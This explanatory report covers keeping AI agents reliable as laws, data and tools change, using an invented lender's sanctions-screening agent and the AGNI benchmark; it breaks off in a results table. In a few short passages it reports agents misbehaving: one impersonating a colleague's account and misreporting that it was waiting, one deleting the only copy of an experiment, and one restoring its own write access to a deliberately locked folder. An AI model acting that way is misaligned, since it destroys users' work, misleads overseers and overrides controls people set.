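# Keeping AI agents reliable when their environment changes: new rules, data drift and unforeseen events

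## What an agent's environment is and how it can change

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. Businesses use agents to repair code, answer customers and process paperwork. Developers test an agent under the conditions that exist at the time, but conditions later change when, for example, a parliament amends a law, a supplier alters its software or a new kind of customer appears. An agent that passed every test can then start to fail, even though nothing inside it has changed. Its owners still have to keep it reliable, and an outside assessor may have to judge whether they have done so.

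The operator is the organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for what it does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is the instructions, tool connections and control code around the model. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires it to have four elements: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; a way to manage what text the model receives; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. An operator can rewrite all of this without retraining the model. Harness code changes much faster than models do, according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), and an update to it can alter an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same.

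The environment is everything outside the agent that affects whether its actions succeed: data, tools, rules, people and other agents. A company register is part of the environment, for example, but the code that queries it is part of the harness. Agents that keep memories can also change while the environment stays the same. Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE*, imagine a customer-support agent that begins to offer refunds outside company policy after thousands of conversations. They call this behavioural drift and distinguish it from changes in the data. An environmental shift is a change outside the agent that makes something its behaviour relied on no longer true. Even a large change is not a shift for an agent that didn't rely on what changed.

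### The lender's screening agent

For example, a business lender in the European Union might use an agent to handle 300 alerts a day. The lender's systems raise an alert when a company applies for a loan or an ownership record changes. For each alert, the agent works out who owns the company and flags any owner who both holds at least 25% and matches a watchlist, such as a list of people under sanctions. A human reviews the flagged cases, and the agent clears the rest. A false positive is a case the agent flags wrongly, and a missed flag is a case it clears but should have flagged.

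Finding the owners can take many steps, because people own companies through other companies. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation counts direct and indirect holdings of 25% or more. Under its Article 52 (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest*, 2024), lenders multiply the holdings along the chain, so someone with 60% of a holding company that owns half of the borrower holds 30% of the borrower. The older EU threshold was "more than 25%". According to the Belgian legal site Lexgo, a holder of exactly 25% starts to count on 10 July 2027. The lender in the example already uses the new threshold.

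The lender is invented, but Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* offers a ready-made agent for the same job. It assembles files on client companies, reviews source documents and packages doubtful cases for compliance staff. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Allen and Hatfield (2025), compared language models with the usual software, which scores how similar two spellings are. The models cut false positives by 92% on average and raised detection by 11% compared with the best software of this kind. Cost and speed still limit their use in payments, but Allen and Hatfield expect them to be used more in slower work, such as checks on borrowers.

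### What changes, in three probabilities

Here the input *x* is an alert with the company's file attached, and the correct answer *y* is either flag or clear. P(x) is the input distribution, or how often each kind of file arrives. P(y|x) is the chance that *y* is the correct answer to file *x*. P(s'|s,a) is the chance that the world moves from state *s* to state *s'* when the agent takes action *a*.

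Data drift is a change over time in P(x), the distribution of inputs. For example, the lender might open an office in a region where family firms are owned through layers of holding companies, so that files with four-link ownership chains go from rare to common. The correct answer for any given file stays the same, but the agent receives more of the files it handles worst.

Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), so that the same file now has a different correct answer. For example, if a company's 40% owner is on no watchlist on Monday, the agent should clear the company. If the list's publisher adds her name on Tuesday, the agent should flag the identical file. An operator who counts the current watchlist as part of the input would call this data drift, but the term probably matters less than whether the agent reads the live list or last month's copy. Usage varies in the literature too. *Perspectives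 on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) uses "data drift" for both kinds of drift, and splits it into covariate shift, which affects only inputs, and semantic shift, which changes the labels. The paper rates semantic shift as the more serious threat because it invalidates the rules a system has learned.

A changed tool alters P(s'|s,a): the agent sends the company register the same query as before and gets a different result. For example, if the register starts reporting holdings as fractions, a quarter share arrives as 0.25 instead of 25. An agent that still compares this number with a threshold of 25 will clear everybody. Sources can also disappear. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, has ended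 ownership reporting for American companies and is deleting data it collected, but lenders must still collect ownership details themselves. An agent that relied on such a source would have to do the same task without that data.

Regulatory change usually causes concept drift. The EU regulation allows a lower ownership threshold of 15% for high-risk sectors such as mining, and the law firm KG Legal expects the European Commission to specify it by 10 July 2029. If the lower threshold applied to mining, the correct result for a watchlisted owner with 18% of a mining company would change from "clear" to "flag". Legal changes can also affect the other probabilities. A FinCEN order of February 2026 let US institutions stop identifying a company's owners again each time it opens a new account. An American screening agent would therefore receive fewer files from these repeat checks, which is a change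 in P(x).

An agent-caused shift comes from the agent's actions or from people's responses to them. For example, applicants learn the ownership threshold, and an owner on a watchlist cuts his stake to 24.9% before applying so that he falls below it.

Unforeseen events are defined by the fact that nobody planned for them, not by which probability they change. For example, if a cyberattack takes the company register offline for two weeks and staff paste scans of paper extracts into the files, both the distribution of the agent's inputs, P(x), and the probabilities of what follows its actions, P(s'|s,a), change at the same time.

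*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) instead groups changes from the agent's side, by what the agent observes, how it can act, which actions the rules permit and how the environment responds. The notation handles changes in permitted actions clumsily. If the lender's security team withdraws the agent's right to open passport scans, one can write this as a new P(s'|s,a), since an action that used to work now fails. But the formula doesn't show that the remedy is to ask a person for permission.

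### Four practical questions about a change

Four questions usually matter more than probabilities to an operator who has just heard of a change or suspects one: did anyone announce it, is it sudden or gradual, did the agent help cause it, and will the resulting errors be visible? The six examples compare on these questions as follows.

| Change | Announced? | Sudden or gradual? | Agent helped cause it? | Do errors show? |
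|---|---|---|---|---|
| More layered ownership files (data drift) | Perhaps, inside the lender | Gradual | No | False positives do, missed flags don't |
| New name on the watchlist (concept drift) | On the day | Sudden | No | Only in a later audit |
| Register reports fractions (changed tool) | Sometimes, in release notes | Sudden | No | No, every query still succeeds |
| 15% threshold for mining (regulatory change) | Yes | Sudden, on a set date | No | Only in an audit or inspection |
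| Owners trim stakes to 24.9% (agent-caused shift) | No | Gradual | Yes | No, each decision follows the rule |
| Register offline (unforeseen event) | No | Sudden | No | The outage does, bad workarounds may not |

Rule changes come with different amounts of notice. The EU gave about three years' notice of its new threshold. The law firm Dorsey tells institutions to watch for a revision of the American rule on customer checks, so they can foresee that change but not its date. FinCEN's February order took effect on the day it was issued, going by the date recorded by the SBA Office of Advocacy, a US government office for small business. That order relaxed a duty, so lenders that did nothing broke no rule. If it had tightened the duty instead, any agent that had not been updated by that day would have been in breach.

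Gradual changes are harder to detect than sudden ones, even with the statistical tests that operators run on incoming data. If the agent helped to cause a change, updating the agent may cause another. For example, owners who kept their stakes at 24.9% may move to 14.9% after the update.

The column on visible errors seems the most troublesome for monitoring that relies on complaints. Reviewers open every flagged case and soon complain about false positives, but nobody opens the cleared cases, so missed cases draw no complaints. Even an audit has limits. According to the regulation's official text on EUR-Lex, companies have up to 28 calendar days to report a change of ownership to the central register, so an auditor who checks the agent against the register may be using last month's owners.

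### Why a shift harms an agent differently from a classifier

A classifier only assigns labels to inputs, so if the inputs shift and the labels get worse, someone can relabel the batch. An agent has usually acted by the time anyone can make such a correction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the account's name back. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a run that the grader scored as solved even though the agent had run out of disk space and deleted the only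 copy of a long experiment to make room.

Agents also rely on assumptions that nobody wrote down. Singh and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves its work in a folder that the instructions never described as writable. The run succeeds because the folder happens to be writable, but the same commands would fail if it were read-only. The screening agent's instructions mention 25% and a watchlist, but not that the register gives percentages or that an empty search result means "no match" rather than "server busy". A classifier has hidden assumptions too, but it receives its input in one fixed form. An agent takes on new assumptions with every tool it starts using, and two runs on the same alert can rely on different ones.

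Small drops in reliability also compound over long tasks. If a task needs N steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability p^N. For a 50-step task, that is 61% at 99% reliability per step and 22% at 97%. If each of the lender's 300 daily alerts took 50 steps, a shift that lowered per-step reliability from 99% to 97% would reduce the expected number handled without a wrong step from about 180 a day to about 65, even though a two-point drop is small enough to be missed in a monthly average of per-step reliability.

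The formula is only a baseline, partly because agents recover from some errors. Wang and colleagues use a small model to show how much this can matter. In their model, a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05 or recovers with probability r. If r = 0, 22% of runs are still clean after 50 steps, the same figure as before. If r = 0.25, about 73% are clean. These parameters are illustrative and were not measured on a real agent.

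Across the 2,518 runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents that made a first mistake still completed the task 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of such runs they never detected the error. After one wrong step, the next was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, so the steps are far from independent. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), one reason is that an early mistake changes the distribution of states from which the agent makes its later decisions. The agent may also reuse a wrong identifier or a faulty table as though it were correct, and *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) points out that the final output can then be internally consistent but wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats errors that compound independently as a useful null model, but expects real runs to end either well or very badly, with little in between.

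Recovery depended heavily on feedback from the environment. Coding agents often missed their own mistakes but got rescued anyway, since broken code tends to produce an error message. A wrongly cleared alert produces none. It seems to follow that the shifts with invisible errors are also the ones an agent is least likely to recover from unaided. Feedback is no guarantee either: in 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record already contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. (An AI model, Claude, did that annotation, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

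Shifts also break the independence assumption across alerts. The register's switch to fractions affects all 300 alerts in the same way, and an operator who reruns the agent and takes a majority vote will mostly get the same wrong answer again.

### Robustness and adaptation

An agent is robust to a change if it keeps working without altering its behaviour, and it adapts if it alters its behaviour to keep working. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness as accuracy under altered conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. It has separate measures for faults such as a tool timing out, harmless changes in the environment such as a new date format, and reworded instructions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also includes robustness to deliberate attacks.

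Singh and colleagues test whether agents can adapt. They keep only changes that make the original solution fail, so an agent has to find another way to finish the same task. Their measure, the adaptation gap, is the success rate in the original environment minus the success rate after the change. If an agent correctly handles 90 of 100 test alerts before a tool change and 70 afterwards, the gap is 20 percentage points. The task and the standard for success must stay fixed, so the measure does not cover a new legal threshold, which changes which answers are right.

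Robustness does not help with that kind of change. An agent that keeps applying 25% after the law has changed the figure to 15% is stable but wrong. Flehmig and colleagues count poor adaptation among the direct sources of unreliability, and even a successful adaptation can be unwelcome. In the read-only folder example, one acceptable solution is for the agent to restore its own write access. That is harmless in a test container, but at the lender, someone may have locked the folder on purpose. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand which changes the agent may work around and which it must refer to a person.

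## Listing an agent's assumptions and modelling expected changes

To decide in advance how an agent should respond to a change, an operator must know what the agent relies on, and few organisations have written that down. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the American research institute RAND developed while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Planners list the assumptions behind an existing plan, identify those that could fail within the planning period, and decide what to watch for and what to do. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly if it proved false. RAND designed the method for armies and companies, but it suits agents well because an agent's harness also rests on assumptions about how the world will behave.

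### Writing the dependency list

The list starts with everything that must stay the same for the agent to work: data sources, the interfaces through which the agent reads them, rules, and other agents. The model version also belongs on the list because, although the model is part of the agent, its supplier usually decides when to retire it. For each entry, the operator records what would make the assumption false, how likely that is, how much notice there would be, and what the agent would then do wrong. Each entry also needs an owner, one named person who is likely to hear of the change and has to act on it. Part of the list for the lender's screening agent might look like this (the probabilities are invented).

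| Assumption | Owner | What would make it false | Chance within a year | Notice | What the agent would do wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The register gives holdings as percentages | Data engineer | A new version of the register's interface | 20% | Weeks, if someone reads the release notes | Clear everybody |
| An empty search result means "no match" | Data engineer | An overloaded register returns empty results | 50% | None | Clear companies it never checked |
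| The threshold is 25% in every sector | Compliance officer | A lower threshold for high-risk sectors | 5% | Months | Clear watchlisted owners who hold 15% to 25% |
| The model version stays the same | Platform manager | The supplier retires it | 60% | Months | Hard to say; perhaps misread ownership charts |
| The agent that reads documents passes on every page | Head of document processing | Someone caps it at ten pages to save money | 15% | None, unless someone mentions it | Miss owners named in an annex |

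The last column takes the most thought. "The register might change" is too vague to act on, but a data engineer can test for "the agent clears everybody". The column also helps rank the assumptions. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, the book that followed the Army work, calls an assumption load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and vulnerable if future events could overturn it. The worst surprises come from assumptions that are both. On that basis, the empty search result is probably the worst entry in the table, since it is likely to fail, would fail without warning, and would produce errors that nobody sees. Seedat, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *What's the next frontier for Data-centric AI?*, give a similar example from finance, where a missing share price can mean either a technical glitch or a deliberate halt in trading.

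Some assumptions are hard to list because nobody knows they are making them. Dewar recommends showing the list to outsiders and telling them it contains every assumption the planners could think of, which invites them to add something obvious. He also warns that a plan can create new assumptions. For example, a lender that adds a second company database as a backup now relies on the two databases spelling names the same way. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) identifies three assumptions that machine-learning work rarely states: that the data doesn't depend on what the system does, that conditions in use match those in testing, and that other agents are things to predict rather than parties who respond. The table above doesn't fully cover the third, since it has no entry for owners who reduce their stakes to stay under the threshold.

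Indirect dependencies are also easy to miss. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Data Environments* how one web request from an agent can start background jobs, call outside services, write files and alter a database. The outcome depends on the state of all of them, so a single entry for "the register" may need to become five or six. Singh and colleagues' method of extracting assumptions from an agent's successful runs can find other indirect dependencies.

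It also helps to record which entries depend on which. *AIMS* (2026) does this in a system that prepares training data for wireless networks. If engineers change the set of beams an antenna can use, the system redefines the training labels but keeps the simulated radio signals, because the conditions behind them have not changed. A change of trajectory invalidates both the sensor data and the radio data. At the lender, a new threshold would make some expected answers in the test set wrong, but the ownership chains that staff had worked out for those tests would still be correct.

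The operator can build checks for some of the listed assumptions into the harness. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a reusable agent skill as having an applicability condition, which checks the agent's goal and observations to determine whether the skill fits the situation. The lender's ownership calculation could have the condition that a company's direct holdings add up to about 100. That condition would fail on the day the register switched to fractions. No such check would reveal a change in the law, so somebody has to follow the law separately.

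### Calendars of announced changes

A change calendar lists each announced change with its date and the entries it affects on the dependency list. Law firms publish ready-made ones. For example, Arendt's *Regulation on prevention of use of financial system for ML/TF purposes (AMLR)* sets out the deadlines under the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, including when the EU's new supervisor, AMLA, must draft detailed standards. Release notes and retirement notices serve the same purpose for tools and models.

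Operators need more than the date and headline of a rule change to model it. The EU rules that apply from July 2027 change the ownership threshold from "more than 25%" to "at least 25%", but they also require a test of control, which covers contracts, voting arrangements and de facto control (Baker McKenzie, 2026). An agent that only adds up shares would miss anyone who controls a company without owning much of it.

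A rule can have a fixed deadline before its content is settled. The 15% threshold for high-risk sectors has its 2029 deadline, but the European Commission will set a lower threshold only if it concludes that one is appropriate, according to the text of Article 52 reproduced by Springlex (2024). Draft standards are even less settled. Springlex's *Article 25 Additional information on the customer and the beneficial owners* (2026) reproduces AMLA's draft on what lenders must find out about some customers and their owners, with a warning that whole articles may be removed before adoption.

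In other cases a rule's content is settled but the date it applies from changes. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule extending its export restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. The rule took effect immediately, according to the law firm Fenwick, but the government then suspended it for a year as part of trade talks with China. Days before the suspension was due to end, the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The data company Kharon reports that experts find the next step hard to predict because it depends on relations between the two countries.

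An operator can still prepare during the wait, since the rule's arithmetic is known. In Kharon's example, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of company C, which owns half of company D. Their combined stake in C is 50%, so the rule restricts C, and it also restricts D because C owns 50% of D. The EU method multiplies the stakes along the chain, which gives the two listed companies 17.5% and 7.5% of D, both below 25%. A business that used the lender's ownership calculator to screen American exports would therefore clear D. The dependency list should include the formula as well as the threshold.

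The standard calendar for American rules in general is the Unified Agenda, in which federal agencies list the regulations they are working on. Dobkin (2026) counts 3,954 actions in the July edition, of which 1,119 were new, so an operator needs some way to filter it. ACUS, the federal body that studies how agencies work, judges that the Agenda predicts some actions reasonably well and others less so. The estimated dates can be wrong, and agencies sometimes classify a rule as long-term when they are about to act on it. They may also issue rules they never listed. An operator who checked every calendar would still have had little time to prepare for the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau filed it on 16 November 2026, it took effect on 19 November, and the firm says parts of it were not generally anticipated.

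### Trends

Most data drift happens without notice, but an operator can often extrapolate it from recent data. Suppose files with layered ownership made up 5% of the lender's alerts two quarters ago, 8% last quarter and 11% this quarter. If their share keeps rising by 3 percentage points a quarter, it will reach 14% next quarter. If the agent is right on 95% of simple files and 70% of layered ones, its overall accuracy would fall from 93.75% two quarters ago to 91.5% next quarter. At 300 alerts a day, wrong results would rise from about 19 to about 26 a day. The lender can then decide whether to improve the agent's handling of layered files before that happens.

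Extrapolating trends works only for quantities that the operator already measures, and only while their causes stay the same. Dewar and colleagues developed their method because the Army's earlier planning extrapolated trends into a single most likely future. They consider that reasonable in stable times such as the Cold War, but trends lose their predictive power when the future is very uncertain. Legal thresholds and file formats don't follow trends, since they stay the same for years and then change suddenly.

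### Scenarios and simulation

A scenario is a written account of a future in which something specific has changed. Planners often commission scenarios from consultants, and Dewar complains that these are well researched but can be hard to relate to the organisation's own problems. He prefers to start with the dependency list, pick an assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, and describe a plausible world in which it has failed. Planners treat the failure as certain during the exercise, so they don't argue about whether it will happen.

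In the scenario, the supplier announces that it will retire the model in 60 days, and the replacement reads scanned ownership charts differently. For the entry about the model version, Dewar's method produces three kinds of output. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is weakening, such as the supplier releasing a successor model. A shaping action makes the failure less likely. For example, the lender could negotiate a contract that keeps the old version available for a year. A hedging action prepares for the failure, for example by running the test alerts on a second model every month so that a tested substitute exists.

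*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives government planners similar advice on a much larger subject. It recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimising for a single prediction, and tying each plan to concrete, observable triggers. It also warns against anchoring on comfortable futures. For an operator, a comfortable future might be one in which every supplier gives the notice its contract requires.

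Scenarios can show what kinds of failure a change would cause, but not how often they would occur. To estimate that, the operator can simulate the change. The easiest way is to replay old data under new conditions. For example, the lender could run last month's alerts with a 15% threshold for mining and count the additional flags. A fuller simulation recreates the agent's surroundings. *ARE* (2025) provides simulated apps in which interfaces change, services become temporarily unavailable, and new events arrive while the agent is working. Biswas and colleagues propose copying the agent into a sandbox, an isolated replica of its working conditions, when monitoring suggests that its behaviour is drifting. They propose running many scenarios there because an agent's behaviour varies between runs, so one run gives little indication of the range of possible outcomes.

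A simulation contains only the responses that somebody built into it. The replay would show how many past applicants crossed the 15% line, but not how many future ones would cut their stakes to 14.9%. Estimating that would require a simulated population of agents or people. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that, for robots, the same predictor can be useful in one regime and misleading in another, because of simulator errors or changes in the environment. A simulator that the operator has checked against today's environment may therefore be least reliable for the changed environment the operator wants to predict.

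The agent probably shouldn't have to do this forecasting on its own. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents were reluctant to call a simulator to see the likely result of an action before taking it, even when doing so improved their foresight.

### How well planning methods work

The evidence is thin and comes from organisations planning their strategy, not from operators of AI agents. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* finds surprisingly few rigorous attempts to evaluate scenario planning. The literature instead offers success stories, which the paper calls extremely weak evidence because they reveal neither the limits of a method nor how it works. It recommends studying failures. The European Environment Agency found 52 pieces of research on how organisations use scenarios and drew lessons about which types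 work where, but it also asked for a broader evidence base. Oliver (2023) lists the tenuous evidence of successful implementation among the main concerns in the academic literature.

RAND's record consists mostly of such stories. In late 2000 its planners pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was taken aback and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company could do so. Dewar concludes that the company was not entirely prepared but not entirely surprised. He admits that prevented surprises are difficult to count. In 1993, Dewar and colleagues had conceded that nobody could prove a planning method's value in the short term, and proposed judging it by whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, since people may find a method useful because it reassures them.

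There is better agreement on how scenarios fail inside organisations. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) argue in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* that the benefits of scenarios depend on linking them to other processes. Managers at an American transport company had lively discussions about the future of electric trucks but were reluctant to present the results to senior executives, because they might look like fiction. At Shell, according to the article's version in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, later scenarios that senior leaders owned were perhaps less brilliant than earlier ones but had a much deeper impact. This is a reason to give every entry on the dependency list an owner with the authority to act on it.

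An agent's operator can get better evidence than a strategist because the agent's environment changes often and the operator keeps records. After a year, the lender can list every change that caused errors and count how many were already on the dependency list. It can also check whether about a fifth of the events it gave a 20% chance actually happened, though it would need dozens of such estimates for the result to mean much.

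### Deciding whether to prepare for a change

Once an entry has a probability and a cost, the operator can work out whether preparing for the change is worth the money. Suppose the lender's compliance officer thinks there is a 60% chance that a lower threshold for high-risk sectors will take effect. If the lender hasn't prepared, it will need 20 days to update and test the agent. To avoid missed flags during that time, it will have the agent flag every watchlist match in those sectors, whatever the size of the stake. This adds 25 false positives per 100 alerts, and each costs 40 euros of a reviewer's time.

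Being unprepared would cost 300 alerts × 0.25 × 40 euros = 3,000 euros a day, or 60,000 euros over 20 days. Preparing now would cost 10,000 euros and cut the delay to 2 days, which would still cost 6,000 euros. Preparation therefore saves 54,000 euros if the rule takes effect and nothing if it doesn't. With a 0.6 probability that the rule takes effect, the expected saving is 0.6 × 54,000 = 32,400 euros, or 22,400 euros after subtracting the cost of preparing.

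The 60% is a guess, but preparation breaks even at a probability of about 19% (10,000 / 54,000), so a compliance officer who thinks the true figure is anywhere between 30% and 90% should still recommend preparing.

Waiting might be better still if the final rule will arrive long enough before its effective date for the lender to do all the work then. The lender could keep its 10,000 euros until it is sure. The expected cost of waiting is 0.6 × (10,000 + 6,000) = 9,600 euros, compared with 10,000 + 0.6 × 6,000 = 13,600 euros for preparing now. Enough notice, which the dependency list records in its own column, is therefore worth 4,000 euros in this case. With only three days' notice, as with the November export rule, waiting would leave the lender unprepared.

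### Choosing between configurations

A similar calculation helps when the operator has to choose how to build the agent without knowing which changes are coming. Suppose the lender has tested two configurations. The "fixed" configuration uses ordinary code to read particular fields from the register. The "flexible" configuration has the model interpret whatever the register returns and compare it with the company's own filings, which is more robust but introduces some errors. The table gives the percentage of test alerts that each handles correctly. The lender estimates the probabilities of no, moderate and severe change at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

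| Configuration | No change | Moderate change | Severe change | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 95 | 60 | 40 | 82.5 | 40 |
| Flexible | 88 | 82 | 75 | 85.5 | 75 |

The fixed configuration would score seven points higher than the flexible one in any test the lender ran under today's conditions, but its average score is lower once possible changes are included. Let *p* be the probability of no change, and keep moderate change twice as likely as severe change. If there is a change, the fixed configuration averages (2 × 60 + 40) / 3 = 53.3 and the flexible one (2 × 82 + 75) / 3 = 79.7. The fixed configuration has the higher overall average if 95*p* + 53.3(1 − *p*) is greater than 88*p* + 79.7(1 − *p*), so the lender would need to be more than 79% sure that conditions will stay the same to choose it.

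Average-case choice means picking the configuration with the best weighted average. Worst-case choice means ignoring the probabilities and picking the one with the best result in the worst scenario. Here both favour the flexible configuration. Ang and colleagues argue that people who adopt agents tend to look at the worst case, because the benefits of automation build up gradually while the damage from failure is sudden and hard to reverse. The lender also has reason to look at the worst case because a change affects all of its alerts at once, so it never gets the average result. On a day of severe change, the fixed configuration would get 180 of its 300 alerts wrong and the flexible one 75.

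Choosing by worst case can also give silly results. A third configuration that scored 76 under all three conditions would beat the flexible one by a single point in the worst case, but the lender would give up 12 points on every ordinary day, even if severe change were a one-in-a-thousand event. The choice also depends on which scenarios are listed. If someone adds a total power failure, every configuration scores zero in the worst case and the rule can't separate them. A sensible compromise is to set a minimum score for each plausible scenario and choose the configuration with the best average among those that meet every minimum. For a screening agent, the operator should probably set separate minimums for missed flags and false positives, because a missed flag can put the lender in breach of sanctions law while a false positive costs 40 euros.

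### What the list leaves out

Critics of this kind of planning can object that the changes that matter most are the ones nobody thinks of, and that a long, tidy list makes people feel safer than they are. A list can also omit an event that somebody has thought of. Dewar's book begins with an example in which a group of American officers meets in 1940 to identify events that could lead to war. One of them suggests a Japanese air attack on the naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismiss the idea out of hand.

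Dewar accepts that no planner can identify every way a plan could fail, but the operator is listing assumptions, which are far fewer than the events that could break them. A cyberattack, a flood, a strike or an unpaid invoice could each take the company register offline. The lender can list the assumption that the register is online, and a procedure for when it isn't, without foreseeing any of these events. Similarly, the officers could have asked what would happen if the fleet were not safe in port, without agreeing on who might attack it or how.

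This reply doesn't cover assumptions that are missing from the list, so the objection stands for those. The objection is a reason not to rely on the list, but only a weak reason not to write one. An operator that takes it seriously should give "no change" a lower probability than its own entries would justify. In the example above, that favours the flexible configuration, provided that unlisted changes do roughly the same kind of damage as listed ones. For the same reason, an assessor should give little credit for the length of a list and instead ask which changes the operator failed to anticipate last year, and whether it has added them since.

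## Testing an agent in altered environments before deployment

The predictions in the last column of the lender's dependency list may be wrong, but the lender can test them by running the agent in an altered copy of the environment before the agent goes live. For example, the lender's engineers expect the agent to clear everybody if the register switches to fractions. But a good agent might notice that every company's owners now seem to hold only 1% of it between them, and work out why.

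### Designing a fair test

The test compares runs in the normal environment with runs in the altered one. The operator should use the same tasks and the same grader (the script or answer key that decides whether a run succeeded) for both. Otherwise a lower score might only mean that the new tasks were harder. It also helps to break one assumption at a time, so that the cause of a failure is clear.

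Testers need to check that the old solution fails in the altered environment, because otherwise the agent has nothing to adapt to. They also need to check that some other solution works, because otherwise even a perfect agent would score zero.

For example, the lender could take 100 past alerts with known answers, 30 of which call for a flag, and build a mock register that returns 0.25 where the real one returns 25. On the mock register, a simple script that compares holdings with 25 should miss all 30 flags, but it should find them if it first multiplies every holding by 100. If both checks succeed, the lender runs the agent on the same alerts with each register, without telling it about the switch.

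A change in the law changes the correct answers, so the lender needs a new answer key and can only measure how well the updated agent's answers match it.

The grader can also be wrong. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,120 tasks in a simulated smartphone and compares two graders on 450 hand-labelled runs. The first was a language model working alone, and only 53% of the runs it passed had succeeded. The second checked every action that changed something against a list of required actions, and used a language model only for flexible items such as the wording of a message. Of the runs it passed, 99% had succeeded.

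### How AGNI builds altered tasks

Singh and colleagues automated this kind of test with a pipeline called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection). It works on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands into a computer to do things such as process files or repair software. AGNI uses the language model GPT-5.5 for every role. The following steps use the read-only folder as an example.

1. A solver attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt passes the grader. Suppose the successful runs save their results in a folder called /workspace.
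2. An analyser reads the runs and a reference solution, and lists the assumptions behind them that the instructions don't guarantee. One is that /workspace is writable.
3. A generator proposes changes that would break these assumptions, such as making /workspace read-only. It rates each proposal for how easy it is to build and how much it should alter the agent's behaviour, and AGNI drops weak proposals and duplicates.
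4. An implementer builds the altered environment and writes an adapted solution, which might restore write access before saving. The instructions don't mention the change.
5. The grader checks both solutions in the altered environment. The original must fail and the adapted one must pass.
6. The solver makes eight fresh attempts in the altered environment, and at least one must pass.
7. An analyser reads those attempts step by step. AGNI discards the task if any successful run shows no sign of adapting, or if any run tried to cheat the grader.

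A task consists of an instruction *I*, an environment *E* and a grader *G*. The altered task, (*I*, *E′*, *G*), changes only the environment. Step 5 requires the original solution *S* to fail in the altered environment, G(*S*, *E′*) = 0, and the adapted solution *S′* to pass, G(*S′*, *E′*) = 1. Each altered task also has a disclosed version, whose instruction states what has changed but not what to do about it.

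Let P_base, P_novel and P_disc be an agent's success rates on the original, altered and disclosed versions. The adaptation gap is then P_base − P_novel, and the disclosed version adds two measures:

- disclosure gain = P_disc − P_novel
- recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

Suppose the lender's agent gets 90 of the 100 alerts right with the normal register. With the mock register it clears everybody, so it is right only on the 70 alerts that call for no flag. When the lender adds a line about fractions to the instructions, the agent gets 84 right. The adaptation gap is 20 points, the disclosure gain is 14 points, and the recovery fraction is 14/20 = 70%. The agent therefore lost most of the 20 points because it didn't work out what had changed, and the rest because it had trouble handling fractions even after the warning.

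AGNI's heavy use of GPT-5.5 can bias the final set of tasks. If GPT-5.5 can overcome a change only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance (0.9^8) that all eight attempts in step 6 fail and AGNI discards the task. The set therefore contains too few of the hardest changes, which probably inflates GPT-5.5's own scores the most. The changes also target GPT-5.5's habits, so they might not affect a model that works differently. Singh and colleagues checked this and found that, depending on the model and task set, agents used the changed component in 90.7% to 99.0% of runs, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided it.

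GPT-5.5 also rated 72% of the changes 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility, but a language model's ratings are weak evidence of what happens in real companies. An operator can test more realistic changes by drawing them from its own incident records and dependency list.

### Results for seven models

The evaluation used 140 task pairs from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Each model attempted each version five times. The table gives the percentage of successful runs before and after the change.

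| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
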